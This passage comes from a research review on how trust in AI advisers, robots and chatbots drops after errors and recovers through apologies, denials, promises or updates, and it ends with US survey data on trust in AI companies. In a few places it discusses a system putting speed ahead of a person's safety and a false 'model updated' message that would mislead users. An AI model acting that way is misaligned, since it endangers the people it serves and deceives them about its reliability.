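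Some participants also saw faults that the researchers had not planned. Eleven people described the arm's movement as faulty because it did not seem to go straight to its target. A company's error records may therefore cover different events from the ones its users react to.

Unnoticed errors are a particular problem with language models because their wrong answers can look much like their right ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people received repeated advice from an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Without feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Reliance started high and fell only when participants had evidence of inaccuracy, so a system can fail every time without losing its users'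 trust if they have no such evidence.

### Comparing the falls and recoveries

The table shows each fall as a share of the original rating. The last column gives the share of the lost trust that people had regained by the final rating.

| Experiment | Before | After failure | Later | Fall | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kox and colleagues, civilians | 4.45 | 2.73 | 3.29 | 39% | 33% |
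| Kox and colleagues, military | 4.19 | 2.71 | 3.43 | 35% | 49% |
| Ebinger and colleagues, late swerves | – | – | – | 35% | – |
| Ebinger and colleagues, early swerves | – | – | – | 31% | All |
| Naderi and colleagues, counting bricks | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 27% | 38% |
| Naderi and colleagues, fetching bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 25% | 44% |
| Han and Ko | About 4.5 | – | About 4.7 | About 21% | All |
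| Hunsicker and colleagues | 2.97 | 2.53 | – | 15% | – |

Two of the rows should be read with caution. The 21% for the investment experiment is the difference between people who saw an error and people who did not. The 15% for the hiring experiment compares the same people's reactions to right and wrong estimates, and some of them saw the wrong estimates first.

The percentages also depend on where a scale begins. On a scale from 1 to 6, a person with no trust left still scores 1. If trust is measured from 1 instead of 0, the civilians in the drone experiment lost half of their trust, not 39%. The share of the loss that people regained is the same either way.

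Trust fell most when the failure was frightening and impossible to miss, as with a smoking bomb in a dark building or a car leaving its lane, and least when people had to check a CV to discover the error. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this is the reason, but it fits the finding that trust did not fall among people who mostly overlooked a robot's misleading cues.

Trust seems to have recovered fully only when people saw the system perform well again before their last rating. The drivers saw the car drive properly for several minutes after the failure, the investors received another round of good advice, and both groups regained all of their trust. The people who worked with the drone or the robot gave their last rating before seeing it succeed again, and regained at most half of the trust they had lost. Abramson and colleagues report a similar result from two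 other experiments on errors, in which trust recovered fairly quickly if the system went on to perform well. Good performance may therefore do more to restore trust than an apology, although no experiment in the table directly compared the two.

### Whether people forgive machines less than other people

These experiments lend little support to the idea that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. Han and Ko tested both human and AI advisers and found no detectable difference in how much an error lowered trust in each, but they still conclude that trust in AI is unusually sensitive to error. Their data do show that people trusted the AI adviser more to begin with. In a separate experiment with 189 people, identical advice received an average trust rating of 4.79 when it came from an AI system and 4.44 when it came from a human expert.

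Ching Guo's master's thesis, *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration* (2026), found the opposite of algorithm aversion. Participants built block structures with guidance from either a person or a humanlike robot. The guide made one mistake, then apologised, explained the mistake and promised to improve. Trust fell more sharply after the person's mistake, and later returned to its starting level for the robot but not for the person. However, participants had trusted the robot less from the start, so they had less trust to lose. Their willingness to rely on the robot returned to its earlier level but remained below their willingness to rely on the person.

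People may also fail to give a machine credit for its successes. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) ran a simulated university advising session with 157 people. In some versions, the human adviser overlooked an invalid course and an AI assistant caught the mistake. This lowered participants' trust in the adviser, even though they ended up with a correct timetable, but it did not raise their trust in the assistant. Slovic argued that people overlook days on which a nuclear plant runs safely, whereas these participants saw the AI system prevent an error.

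### Early and late failures

Researchers disagree about whether a failure does more harm early in a relationship or later. Abramson and colleagues identified two experiments that varied the timing of errors. Late errors were found to be more damaging in one, and early errors in the other.

Ebinger and colleagues suggest that two earlier studies disagreed in a similar way because they measured trust differently. One used a questionnaire at the end, when people who had seen a late failure had not had time to regain trust. The other added up changes in trust during the session, which counts more of the recovery period after an early failure than after a late one.

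A study could find either early or late failures more damaging even if timing had no effect on how trust falls and recovers. Suppose a failure always lowers trust from 70 to 40, and trust then recovers by 6 points a minute. If the failure happens two minutes into a 15-minute drive, trust is back at 70 by minute 7 and stays there. If it happens at minute 13, trust has reached only 52 when the drive ends, so a final questionnaire would make the late failure look worse. But the early failure keeps trust below 70 for five minutes and the late one for only two, so an average over the whole drive would make the early failure look worse.

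Ebinger and colleagues avoided both problems by comparing the ratings just before and just after a failure, which gave their figures of 31% and 35%. They had expected early failures to do more harm, because new users understand a system less well. They found a difference in the opposite direction, but it was not statistically significant. With 20 drivers in each group, the experiment could have ruled out only a large effect. Its results are compatible with early failures lowering ratings by up to 12 percentage points more than late ones, or late failures lowering them by up to 19 points more.

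The Beta model predicts that experience with a system protects trust when the system fails. The driving experiment shows no sign of this, but it is a weak test. The "late" failure came after drivers had spent less than 15 minutes with what they believed was a new version of the system, far less experience than a year of daily use would give them.

### What happens when failures continue

In the best-known experiment on repeated failures, *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. None of the repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after the third mistake. In a University of Michigan press release, Robert said the result supports the adage "three strikes and you're out" and may show a limit on when trust can be fully restored.

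This design provides only weak support for that conclusion. *When Robots Say No* points out that the robot kept making mistakes, so people may not have had time to regain their trust before the next one. Recovery can also be incomplete after a single failure, as in the drone experiment, where civilians had regained only a third of their lost trust. To show that the third failure is special, researchers would have to compare groups that saw one, two or three failures, each followed by an equally long period of good work.

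The effect of an attempt to repair trust may also change during a series of failures. CPS-VO, an online research archive, lists a related experiment in which 100 people saw three violations. People's attitudes affected how well apologies and other repairs worked, and this effect varied from one violation to the next. An experiment with one failure and one apology is therefore a poor guide to how well apologies would work after repeated failures.

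Trust may be especially hard to regain after an AI system makes an overconfident error. In a betting game run by Dhuliawala and colleagues (2023), a few confident but wrong answers were enough to damage trust, which then recovered very slowly. The expectations set by the system also mattered in the drone experiment, where a stated certainty of 70% reduced how much trust civilians lost after an error.

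People could also become indifferent to errors that repeat, and the driving experiment offers slight evidence of this. In the group that experienced early swerves, trust fell after the first swerve but was already rising again ten seconds after the second ended. Drivers may have learned from the first swerve that the car would return to its lane without an accident, and so learned little from the second.

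In the robot experiment by Naderi and colleagues, failures in the two tasks lowered trust by almost the same proportion. This is not evidence to the contrary, because some students had the counting task first and others had the fetching task first, so the result compares two kinds of task rather than a first and a second failure.

Of the two models of gradual loss, the Beta model predicts that each successive failure reduces trust by less than the one before, while the two-type model predicts that the losses grow at first. The drivers' reaction to the second swerve fits the Beta model better, but two swerves about two minutes apart aren't enough to choose between the models, because someone who reacts little to a second error may still change their mind about the system after a twentieth.

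### How much people differ

Average trust can change over time in a way that matches few individuals. In Guo and Yang's test of the Beta model, some people's trust swung widely and a few never trusted the drones at all. A failure can't lower the trust of those few, so including them makes the average loss of trust smaller than it was among everyone else.

Responses in the driving experiment probably varied similarly. Among drivers who experienced early swerves, trust fell by an average of 31%, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals spread around the average) of 27 percentage points. Some drivers must have changed their ratings very little, while others lost far more than a third of their trust. This spread is more important than the average for predicting how many users will leave after a failure, because the people who lose the most trust are the most likely to leave.

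These differences come partly from how much people know about the subject. In the investment experiment, people who knew more about finance lost more trust after the error and regained more afterwards, perhaps because they were better at judging what the error meant. If so, a developer's most expert customers could be the first to lose trust in a product that gets worse and to return once it improves.

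Prior attitudes may also affect how people respond to a failure. Naderi and colleagues compared the five students most optimistic about robots with the five most pessimistic. After a failure, the optimists still trusted the robot more than they had at the start. In the fetching task, the pessimists' trust fell back after the failure and fell further after the apology. Groups of five are far too small to support a general claim, but the pattern resembles the findings of the surveys on nuclear power and genetically modified food, in which people interpreted events to fit what they already believed.

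### What a short experiment leaves out

Participants in these experiments had little to lose. The investors risked no money of their own, the people who followed the drone were watching videos, and the drivers could not crash. Ebinger and colleagues tried to create a real risk by telling drivers that half their payment depended on how they performed in the rain, although everyone eventually received the full amount. Higher stakes could change the results considerably. In one experiment that Abramson and colleagues reviewed, trust collapsed abruptly after errors in high-stakes systems, while people in low-stakes situations often continued to trust a system that had made identical errors.

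Participants had also only just begun to trust these systems. The drone had given one correct warning before it failed, and the investment adviser had given one round of good advice. A nurse who has used the same software for three years has more evidence that it works, and has probably organized her work around it. She might treat one error as an exception, or she might feel more let down than a volunteer who first used the system ten minutes earlier. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

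Ratings of trust can miss changes in behaviour. In the hiring experiment, half of the participants saw a chart that explained each of the program's estimates. The chart had no detectable effect on their stated trust in the program, but when the estimates were wrong, participants who saw the chart followed them more closely than those who did not. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of people who use language models, some respondents contradicted themselves, saying that they checked everything a model produced but also that they accepted its summaries uncritically.

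The most serious limitation of these experiments is that they are short. The robot experiment was one of the longer ones, and its sessions lasted between 90 minutes and two hours. Recent research on language models has the same limitation. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) studied how people respond when a chatbot corrects its own mistake, but each participant talked to the chatbot only once and saw one correction. The paper leaves to future research whether such corrections still work after repeated mistakes or stop working beyond some threshold. People who use a chatbot every day for months have time to forget errors, hear about other people's bad experiences and find alternatives, none of which can happen in an hour.

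### Many small errors or one large one

None of the experiments described here compares many small errors with one large error that causes the same total harm. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether trust falls more through gradual erosion or a single violation. A large error may lower trust more than a small one only because it causes more harm.

An experiment could give each participant 100 tasks and an AI adviser. In one group the adviser would make ten errors that cost the participant $10 each, and in another it would make one error that cost $100. A third group would see no errors. After every task, participants would rate their trust and choose whether to keep using the adviser. All three groups would finish with the same long run of correct advice. The researchers would have to point out every error, since participants might otherwise miss some of the small ones.

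Even then, one adviser would be right 90% of the time and the other 99%, although their errors would cost users the same amount in total. Someone who counts errors should lose more trust in the first adviser, while someone who counts money should lose equal trust in both. The Beta model allows for either reaction, depending on how much weight a person gives to a $100 error.

The existing experiments support conflicting guesses about how repeated small errors affect trust. The second swerve in the driving simulator seems to have reduced trust less than the first, which suggests that ten small errors would do less damage than their number implies. But the robot that kept making mistakes never fully regained people's trust, while a single error in the investment experiment had almost no effect one round later. This suggests that small errors could do more lasting damage if each comes before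 people have recovered from the previous one. Han and Ko list gradual degradation among the kinds of failure that researchers should examine next.

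## Experiments on the kind of violation and on repair

After a failure, people might lose trust because of why it happened as well as how much harm it caused. To study this, researchers can keep the failure the same and change what participants learn about its cause, so that any difference in trust comes from that information rather than from the amount of harm. Many of these experiments also include an apology, a denial or some other response, because the best response may depend on the cause.

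### Incompetence and dishonesty between people

In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues showed 200 students a filmed job interview with an accountant. The recruiter mentioned that the applicant had been accused of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. Half the students heard that she had not known the tax rules well enough, and half heard that she had done it on purpose. The applicant then either apologised and said it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics.

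An apology generally worked better than a denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The pattern was clearest in students' ratings of her integrity. It also appeared in whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence.

Kim and colleagues explain this with Reeder and Brewer's theory that one dishonest act reveals more about a person than one poor performance. An apology lowers trust by confirming guilt, but raises it by suggesting that the person will behave better in future. After a competence violation, the guilt reveals little about the person, so the prospect of improvement matters more. After an integrity violation, the guilt reveals a lot, and observers may doubt that the person can change.

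As an illustration, the two-type model starts a user's belief in the developer at 0.95. Proof of a concealment would lower it to 0.28, and proof of an ordinary incident would lower it to 0.93. If the user thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, belief falls about halfway to those values, to 0.61 for the concealment and 0.94 for the incident. A confession then lowers belief by another 0.33 for the concealment, but only 0.01 for the incident.

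In a second experiment, with 444 students, an official memo revealed after the interview whether the applicant was guilty, and the same pattern appeared. Students usually trusted a guilty applicant less if she had denied the accusation than if she had apologised. But when she had understated the income on purpose, a false denial made almost no difference to most of the ratings, including the rating of her integrity. Because lying did little further harm to trust in a dishonest applicant, Kim and colleagues suggest that managers should reward honesty more strongly.

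In two laboratory studies, *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found that silence is a poor response to both kinds of violation. Like an apology, it doesn't remove the suspicion of guilt, and like a denial, it gives no sign that the person will change. These findings conflict with common advice to companies. According to *Denial outperforms apology* (Fuoli et al.), crisis communication researchers have generally regarded an apology as the best way to restore a company's image.

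### Recovery after a lie

The people who judged the accountant were strangers who watched her for a few minutes, whereas *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) followed trust over seven rounds of a game with 262 participants, nearly all of student age. In each round, a player could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If the player passed it, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return.

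The partner was fictitious. It returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the last five, and players saw its decision even when they had kept their money. Before each of the first two rounds, half of the players received a note in which the partner falsely offered to return $12. All players therefore saw the same selfish and then fair behaviour, but only half saw the partner lie.

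The table shows how much the lies changed the chance that players who received no later message would pass the money. The figures come from a statistical model that closely matched the players' choices.

| Round | Effect of the lies on the chance of passing the money |
|---|---|
| 2 | +35 percentage points |
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | −15 |
| 5 | −30 |
| 6 | −36 |
| Long run (projected) | −37 |

At first, the second false offer persuaded more players to pass their money. By round 3, when both groups had seen the partner return nothing twice, the lies no longer made a difference. Once the partner started to behave well, players whose partner had been selfish but had not lied regained their trust, while those who had been lied to regained only part of it. An experiment that ended at round 3 would not have detected this damage.

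Selfish behaviour alone therefore made trust drop suddenly and then recover, but when it was combined with lies, the drop lasted. It is less certain how long the drop lasted, because the players saw only a few rounds of fair behaviour before their last decision. The long-run figure is therefore a projection, with a standard error of 17 points.

The experiment also gives some support to the idea that people withdraw when their trust falls below a personal threshold. Players rated their trust in every round. For 238 of the 262 players, all the ratings from rounds when they kept the money were at or below their lowest rating from rounds when they passed it. A fixed threshold would produce this pattern, but players who made the same choice every time fit it automatically.

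Both studies kept the harm constant, so they show that the meaning of a failure matters, but not that it matters more than the size of the harm. Testing that would require varying both, for instance by comparing a lie that cost $1 with an honest mistake that cost $100.

### A robot's mistake and a robot's choice

An AI system can also cause harm either by mistake or because it gave priority to something else. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, compared the two in a computer game. Forty-four students each went on two military scouting missions behind a guide meant to steer them around explosives. The guide was a human soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half.

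The guide first led the student safely past one explosive, but then another went off a few metres ahead. On one mission, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Students rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity three times, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
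|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Mistake | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Mistake | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion hurt the guide's reputation for ability most. When the guide admitted a mistake, its ratings for benevolence and integrity recovered almost completely, and its ability rating partly recovered. When it instead described a deliberate choice, its integrity rating hardly changed and its benevolence rating fell further. An explanation can therefore lower trust if it gives people unwelcome information.

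Kox and colleagues found the same pattern for the human and the robot, but with 22 students in each group, they could have missed a moderate difference between the two. Every group received an explanation, so some of the recovery might have happened without one. That possibility would not explain why benevolence fell after the choice. But the guide said "I failed" only when it had made a mistake, so the lack of that admission after the choice may have contributed to the difference.

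Students liked the guide less if it had chosen the risk. But the experiment did not detect any difference in whether they would take it on another mission, so people may think worse of a system's motives without changing how much they rely on it.

The students had good reason to react differently to the two explanations. An engineer can replace a weak sensor, but a robot that puts speed ahead of its companion's safety will do so on every mission until somebody changes its priorities. Their lower trust after the robot chose speed may have been better calibrated than their initial trust.

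### Chatbots as friends and servants

The role a chatbot plays can also affect how users interpret its failures. Mou, Ye and Ma (2026), in *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, had 132 students in China invest virtual coins over seven rounds on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A researcher was actually typing Tobi's messages from a script. Tobi called half the students "friend" and chatted casually, and called the others "master" and spoke like a servant. The investments lost money in rounds 4 and 6.

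After the first loss, trust in the friend chatbot fell by 1.53 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and trust in the servant chatbot fell by 2.58. Mou and colleagues had expected a larger drop for the friend, because users might experience its failure as a betrayal. Students may have expected more competence from a servant. A bad investment tip is a competence violation, so the experiment did not test how people react when a friendly chatbot lies to them.

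Neither the students' ratings nor their investments recovered detectably faster with the friendly chatbot than with the servant. The results therefore do not support the abstract's claim that the friendly chatbot helped to repair trust.

Across all students, the average trust rating was 8.23 before the first loss and 6.18 after it. It recovered to 7.34, fell to 5.53 after the second loss, and ended at 7.06. Each loss lowered trust by about two points, and each recovery stopped below the previous peak. Repeated failures could therefore cause gradual erosion even if trust partly recovers after each one.

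Although the students' trust declined, their investments averaged 76 coins out of 100 before the first loss, 71 after it, and 79 after the second. Mou and colleagues suspect that many students gambled in the final round. Anyone who looked only at reliance in this experiment would have missed most of the decline in trust.

### Comparing apologies, promises, denials and updates

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested several responses to the same AI failure. They asked 300 people to judge whether a simulated AI had identified pictures correctly. Half saw shapes and half saw animals. Some pictures were familiar, such as a circle or a cat, and others were not, so participants could check only some of the answers themselves.

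The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten, and 80% in the last ten. Average trust fell by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale during the middle ten trials. Before the last ten, participants received one of four messages or none. The table shows the difference in final trust between each message group and the group that received no message, after adjusting for earlier trust.

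| Message | What the message tries to change | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers have updated the model | The belief that the cause of the errors remains | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | The belief that the AI does not regret its errors | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise to improve | Expectations about future answers | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | The belief that the AI was at fault | −0.24 | −0.34 |

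Only the update message did detectably better than no message. The apology did better than the denial, but Pareek and colleagues report that its advantage over no message was not statistically significant. The AI's accuracy improved equally in every group, so the differences came from the messages.

The update message raised trust above its starting level, although the AI was no more accurate at the end than at the beginning. Participants were willing to believe in an improvement that they could only partly check, so a message this effective can cause overtrust.

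An apology may restore less trust than a company would hope. In the AI doctor experiment by Chen and colleagues, bad advice about fish oil lowered trust from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale. Trust then rose to only 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss. Every participant received some kind of repair message, so there was no comparison group, and the messages may not have caused even this recovery.

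The wording made little difference. Average trust was 3.99 when the AI doctor took the blame for using inaccurate information and 3.77 when it blamed the patient for not providing enough. Sympathy worked slightly better than detailed information (3.98 versus 3.77). Even the best of the eight combinations tested left trust at 4.38, about a point below where it started.

Almost all the benefit of taking the blame came from doctors that looked like an ordinary chat window, where trust rose from 3.49 to 3.96. When the doctor looked human-like, trust was 4.01 if it took the blame and 4.06 if it blamed the patient. Chen and colleagues conclude that a human-like doctor does better to blame outside causes, but a difference of 0.05 is far too small to support this.

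Other research favours accepting blame and explaining the error. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, an online study of 37 people, participants thought AI agents were more intelligent and likeable when the agents sincerely accepted blame than when they shifted it to others. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to compare three kinds of apology from a chatbot. The study measured which apologies people preferred, and these are not necessarily the ones that restore trust. People generally preferred an apology with an explanation to a routine or sympathetic one, but sometimes favoured sympathy when the chatbot's error involved bias.

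**Denials.** Denial helped the accountant but not the AI. One likely reason is that nobody had seen the accountant do anything wrong. Pareek's participants had watched the AI call a rectangle a circle, so a denial could not persuade them it was innocent and could only make it look dishonest as well as incompetent. One participant wrote that the denial made the AI "appear deceptive". The AI's error was also a competence violation, for which Kim and colleagues had found denial to be the weaker response.

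A promise can restore trust quickly. In the game with the selfish partner, some players received a note before round 3 in which the partner promised to return $9 every time. Among players whose partner had not lied, this raised the chance of passing the money by 58 percentage points in that round. By round 5, the partner's fair behaviour had also won over most of the players who had received no promise, and the effect of the promise was down to 15 points. The projected long-run effect was zero.

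If the partner had already broken two promises, a new promise raised the chance that players would pass the money in round 3 by only about 7 percentage points. A broken promise therefore both limits how far trust recovers and makes the next promise less believable. The apology alone had no detectable effect in any round after the players received it.

The AI's promise may have failed partly because it was vague. After one round, a player can check whether a promise to return $9 was kept, but it is much harder to tell whether an AI has kept a promise to improve. Pareek and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people found promises like "I promise to do better" the least believable. Even a specific promise becomes a liability if the system fails again, which may be part of the reason no repair strategy fully restored trust in the robot that made three mistakes.

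**Demonstrated improvement.** In the money game, good behaviour restored trust more lastingly than words did. Players regained trust in a partner who had not lied, even if they received no message. In the picture task, better accuracy without a message restored only part of the lost trust, perhaps because improvement can restore trust only to the extent that users can see it, and participants could not check the AI's answers on unfamiliar pictures.

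### Why the results are mixed

Studies of robots have produced conflicting results even on basic questions. Kox and colleagues note that in some, denial worked better after integrity violations and apology worked better after failures of ability, while in others the opposite was true. Differences between the experiments could account for much of this conflict.

Messages do not all work in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe three routes to repair in earlier research. A message can change what people believe about the cause of the failure, it can mend the relationship and calm their anger, or something outside the relationship, such as a rule or a safeguard, can make another failure less likely. An explanation mainly uses the first route and a sympathetic apology the second. A user who wants to know whether the next dose will be correct gains little from sympathy, and one who feels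 insulted gains little from a technical report. (The third route depends mostly on what companies and regulators do, and less on how a chatbot words its reply.)

A message can also have opposite effects on different parts of trust. When the robot explained that it had chosen the quickest route, its rating for ability rose but its rating for benevolence fell. Whether the explanation appeared to repair trust would therefore depend on which of the two was measured.

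The timing of the measurement also matters. In Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment, the promise looked like a powerful remedy at round 3, but its effect was no longer detectable by round 6. Pareek's participants rated their trust only after ten more trials, when any early benefit of a promise could have faded. Kox and Chen measured trust soon after the message, so their experiments may have detected effects that would not have lasted.

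Finally, people disagree about whether a machine can mean what it says. Some of Pareek's participants forgave the AI because it seemed to regret its mistakes, but another wrote that "AI doesn't have feelings to apologise". One took the promise as a sign that the AI was learning, while another thought a machine's promise could not be authentic. If these reactions partly cancel out, a message can have an average effect near zero even though it helps with some users and annoys others.

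### Whether people blame the software or its developer

Knowles and Richards's objection to crediting machines with integrity also applies to this research. If only a developer or deployer can commit an integrity violation, an experiment that measures a robot's "integrity" is measuring participants' mistaken belief that the robot can have it.

Some people do attribute intentions to AI systems. One of Pareek's participants said the update message made them less suspicious that the AI, which only identified shapes, was giving wrong answers on purpose. But people may still judge machines and humans by different standards. Kox and colleagues cite research in which people judged humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by results. In another study they cite, people judged a robot more harshly than a human for a failure of ability, but less harshly for a failure of integrity or benevolence.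 Kox and colleagues' own experiment found neither difference.

Kox and colleagues also trace a system's choices back to its developers. Their example is a security robot that patrols car parks. Its design puts safety ahead of privacy, so people who feel watched may come to distrust the robot, the company that built it and the company that deployed it. The experiment did not test this argument.

The experiment suggests that people can divide the blame for a failure. In written answers, some students distinguished the guide from its sensor, whether the guide was a robot or a human. One wrote that the robot "bases its decisions on what its sensors detect". This may be why admitting to a weak sensor did not lower the guide's rating for ability. The drone study in Abramson's review, however, suggests that opinions of a machine and of its engineers are connected.

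The experiments by Kox, Pareek, Chen and Mou measured trust in the guide, the AI, the doctor or the chatbot, and none compared it with trust in the developer. Mou and colleagues invented an art investment company to run the game, but they asked students how much they trusted Tobi, not the company. These results therefore cannot show how much of the distrust would have extended to a real developer.

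The objection also matters less than it first appears, because a robot's choice can be informative even if nobody believes that it meant any harm. A student who learns that the robot favours speed can predict that it will take the same risk again, whether they attribute this to its character or its code. But someone has to change the robot's settings to correct the problem, whereas a person who has acted selfishly can decide to behave better.

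That may help explain why the update message worked better than the AI's apology or promise. It reported something a developer can do, and it did not require users to believe that software has feelings. But the AI in the experiment was simulated, and no one had updated a model. If a real company sent such a message without fixing anything, it would be lying to users who had already experienced the AI's errors.

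## What surveys and records of use show over time

Several years of opinion surveys on AI, mostly from the United States, don't show a steady decline in trust. Trust in AI companies rose until 2025, then fell part of the way back. Concern about AI jumped around 2023 and has stayed near the new level.

### Concern, approval and trust

Headlines about AI often mix up concern, approval and trust. Someone who believes that a company is honest and its product works may still worry about losing their job to it, precisely because it works. Approval is a judgement of whether AI is good or bad overall, and a person can approve of AI without being willing to depend on any one company.

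Pew Research Center (2026) asks about concern, specifically whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents a survey run with Bentley University, with questions about approval (whether AI does more harm than good) and trust in deployers (how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly).

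The best series on trust in developers comes from Morning Consult, which polls people every day about thousands of brands. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) averages the company's results for ten AI brands, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's Gemini and xAI. Respondents say whether they trust each brand "to do the right thing". Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asks about the product instead, and how much of the time people can trust AI-generated information. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two surveys, mostly of the same people, about AI's likely impact on the country.

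| Survey | What the question measures | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Concern about AI in daily life | Yearly, 2021 to 2026; latest 22–28 June 2026 | More concerned than excited: 37%, 38%, 52%, 51%, 50%, 52% |
| Gallup | Approval of AI | 2023, 2025, 2026 | More harm than good: 40%, 31%, 39% |
| Gallup | Trust in businesses that use AI | 2025, 2026 | A lot or some: 31%, 27% |
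| Laughlin | Trust in ten AI brands | January 2025, October 2025, April 2026 | Average net trust: 6.2, 12.1, 8.5 |
| Laughlin | Trust in AI in general | August 2025, 6 May 2026 | None at all: 27%, 36% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Trust in AI's information | Released April 2025 and March 2026 | Trust it most or almost all of the time: about 21% both times |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Expected impact on the US | 17 February–20 March and 16 June–19 July 2026 | Negative: 41.9%, 39.5% |

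Only figures from the same row are comparable, because question wording has a large effect on the answers. In spring 2026, for example, the ten AI brands had an average net trust of +8.5. When Morning Consult asked whether people could trust AI companies to use AI responsibly, net trust was −14.

A change in a poll's wording can also look like a change of opinion. At the start of April 2026, 23% of Americans told the pollster YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make ethical decisions. In late July, only 11% said they trusted it to do so. But YouGov offered a graded scale in the first poll and seems to have asked for a yes or no in the second, and many people with "a fair amount" of trust would probably have answered no.

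### A jump in concern, then a plateau

Pew's series is the longest, and almost all of its rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Concern may therefore have risen because people began to encounter the technology in their lives, rather than because it failed. Since 2023 the figure has moved by no more than two points, about what chance alone would produce.

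The average is flat, but it combines large changes in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks the figures down by age.

| Age | 2022 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 43% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 45% | 61% | 59% |
| All adults | 38% | 52% | 52% |

Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Among under-30s, it has risen steadily since 2024, from 39% to 47% to 55%, which is much closer to gradual change than to a sudden jump. The share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

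Some of this rise may come from changes in who belongs to the age group rather than from people changing their minds. Anyone aged 18 to 22 in 2026 was too young for the 2021 survey, and those aged 25 to 29 in 2021 have since moved into the next age group. If each new set of adults starts out warier than the last, concern among young adults will rise even if no individual becomes more worried.

### Trust in companies rose before it fell

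In the Bentley-Gallup survey, trust in businesses' use of AI rose for two years, then fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026. Gallup calls the drop slight, and trust is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Among adults under 30, trust fell further, from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

Americans' view of AI's ability improved slightly between 2023 and 2026, so their loss of trust does not seem to come from a belief that AI has become less capable. The share who think AI drives a car worse than people do fell by seven points, and the share who think it gives worse medical advice fell by five. Americans' doubts about businesses may have more to do with what Mayer and colleagues call benevolence or integrity. Consistent with this, Morning Consult found that only 12% of Americans agreed that AI company leaders are generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed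 that the companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks.

Average net trust in the ten AI brands roughly doubled between January and October 2025, then fell by 3.6 points by April 2026. It was still higher than in January 2025, so whether trust "declined" depends on the baseline. Laughlin notes that the downturn coincided with news of layoffs that companies attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. The series can't show which of these mattered. It also combines the data by month or quarter, which would smooth out a sharp fall.

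The same report also gives net trust of 11.7 among all respondents in March and April 2026, barely below the October peak. Laughlin does not explain the difference, but averaging a different selection of brands could produce it.

Net trust can also fall without anyone losing trust. On average, 25% of Americans trusted each brand in March and April 2026, 17% distrusted it, and 58% had no opinion. Suppose 4% of Americans hear of a company for the first time and decide they distrust it. Its net trust drops by four points, more than the whole fall since October, although nobody has stopped trusting it. 73% of people had no opinion of Anthropic, so most of the public had no existing trust in it that a scandal could reduce.

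Over the year to April 2026, Gemini gained 6 points and Anthropic gained 1.4, while OpenAI lost 2.2 and xAI lost 5.5. Among Democrats, average net trust in the ten brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while among Republicans it stayed near 18. Everyone had access to the same products, so a decline in quality is a poor explanation for that gap. Yet in the Bentley-Gallup survey, trust fell more among Republicans than in any other political group, from 41% to 35%. That survey covers businesses in general rather than AI brands, so Republicans may have become warier only of businesses in general.

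Morning Consult also asked about AI in general, and those answers show a clearer loss of trust. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the share of Americans who trust AI "a lot" or "some" fell from 44% to 37%, while the share with no trust at all rose by nine points. Two readings can't show whether the loss was gradual or sudden.

### The same products in other countries

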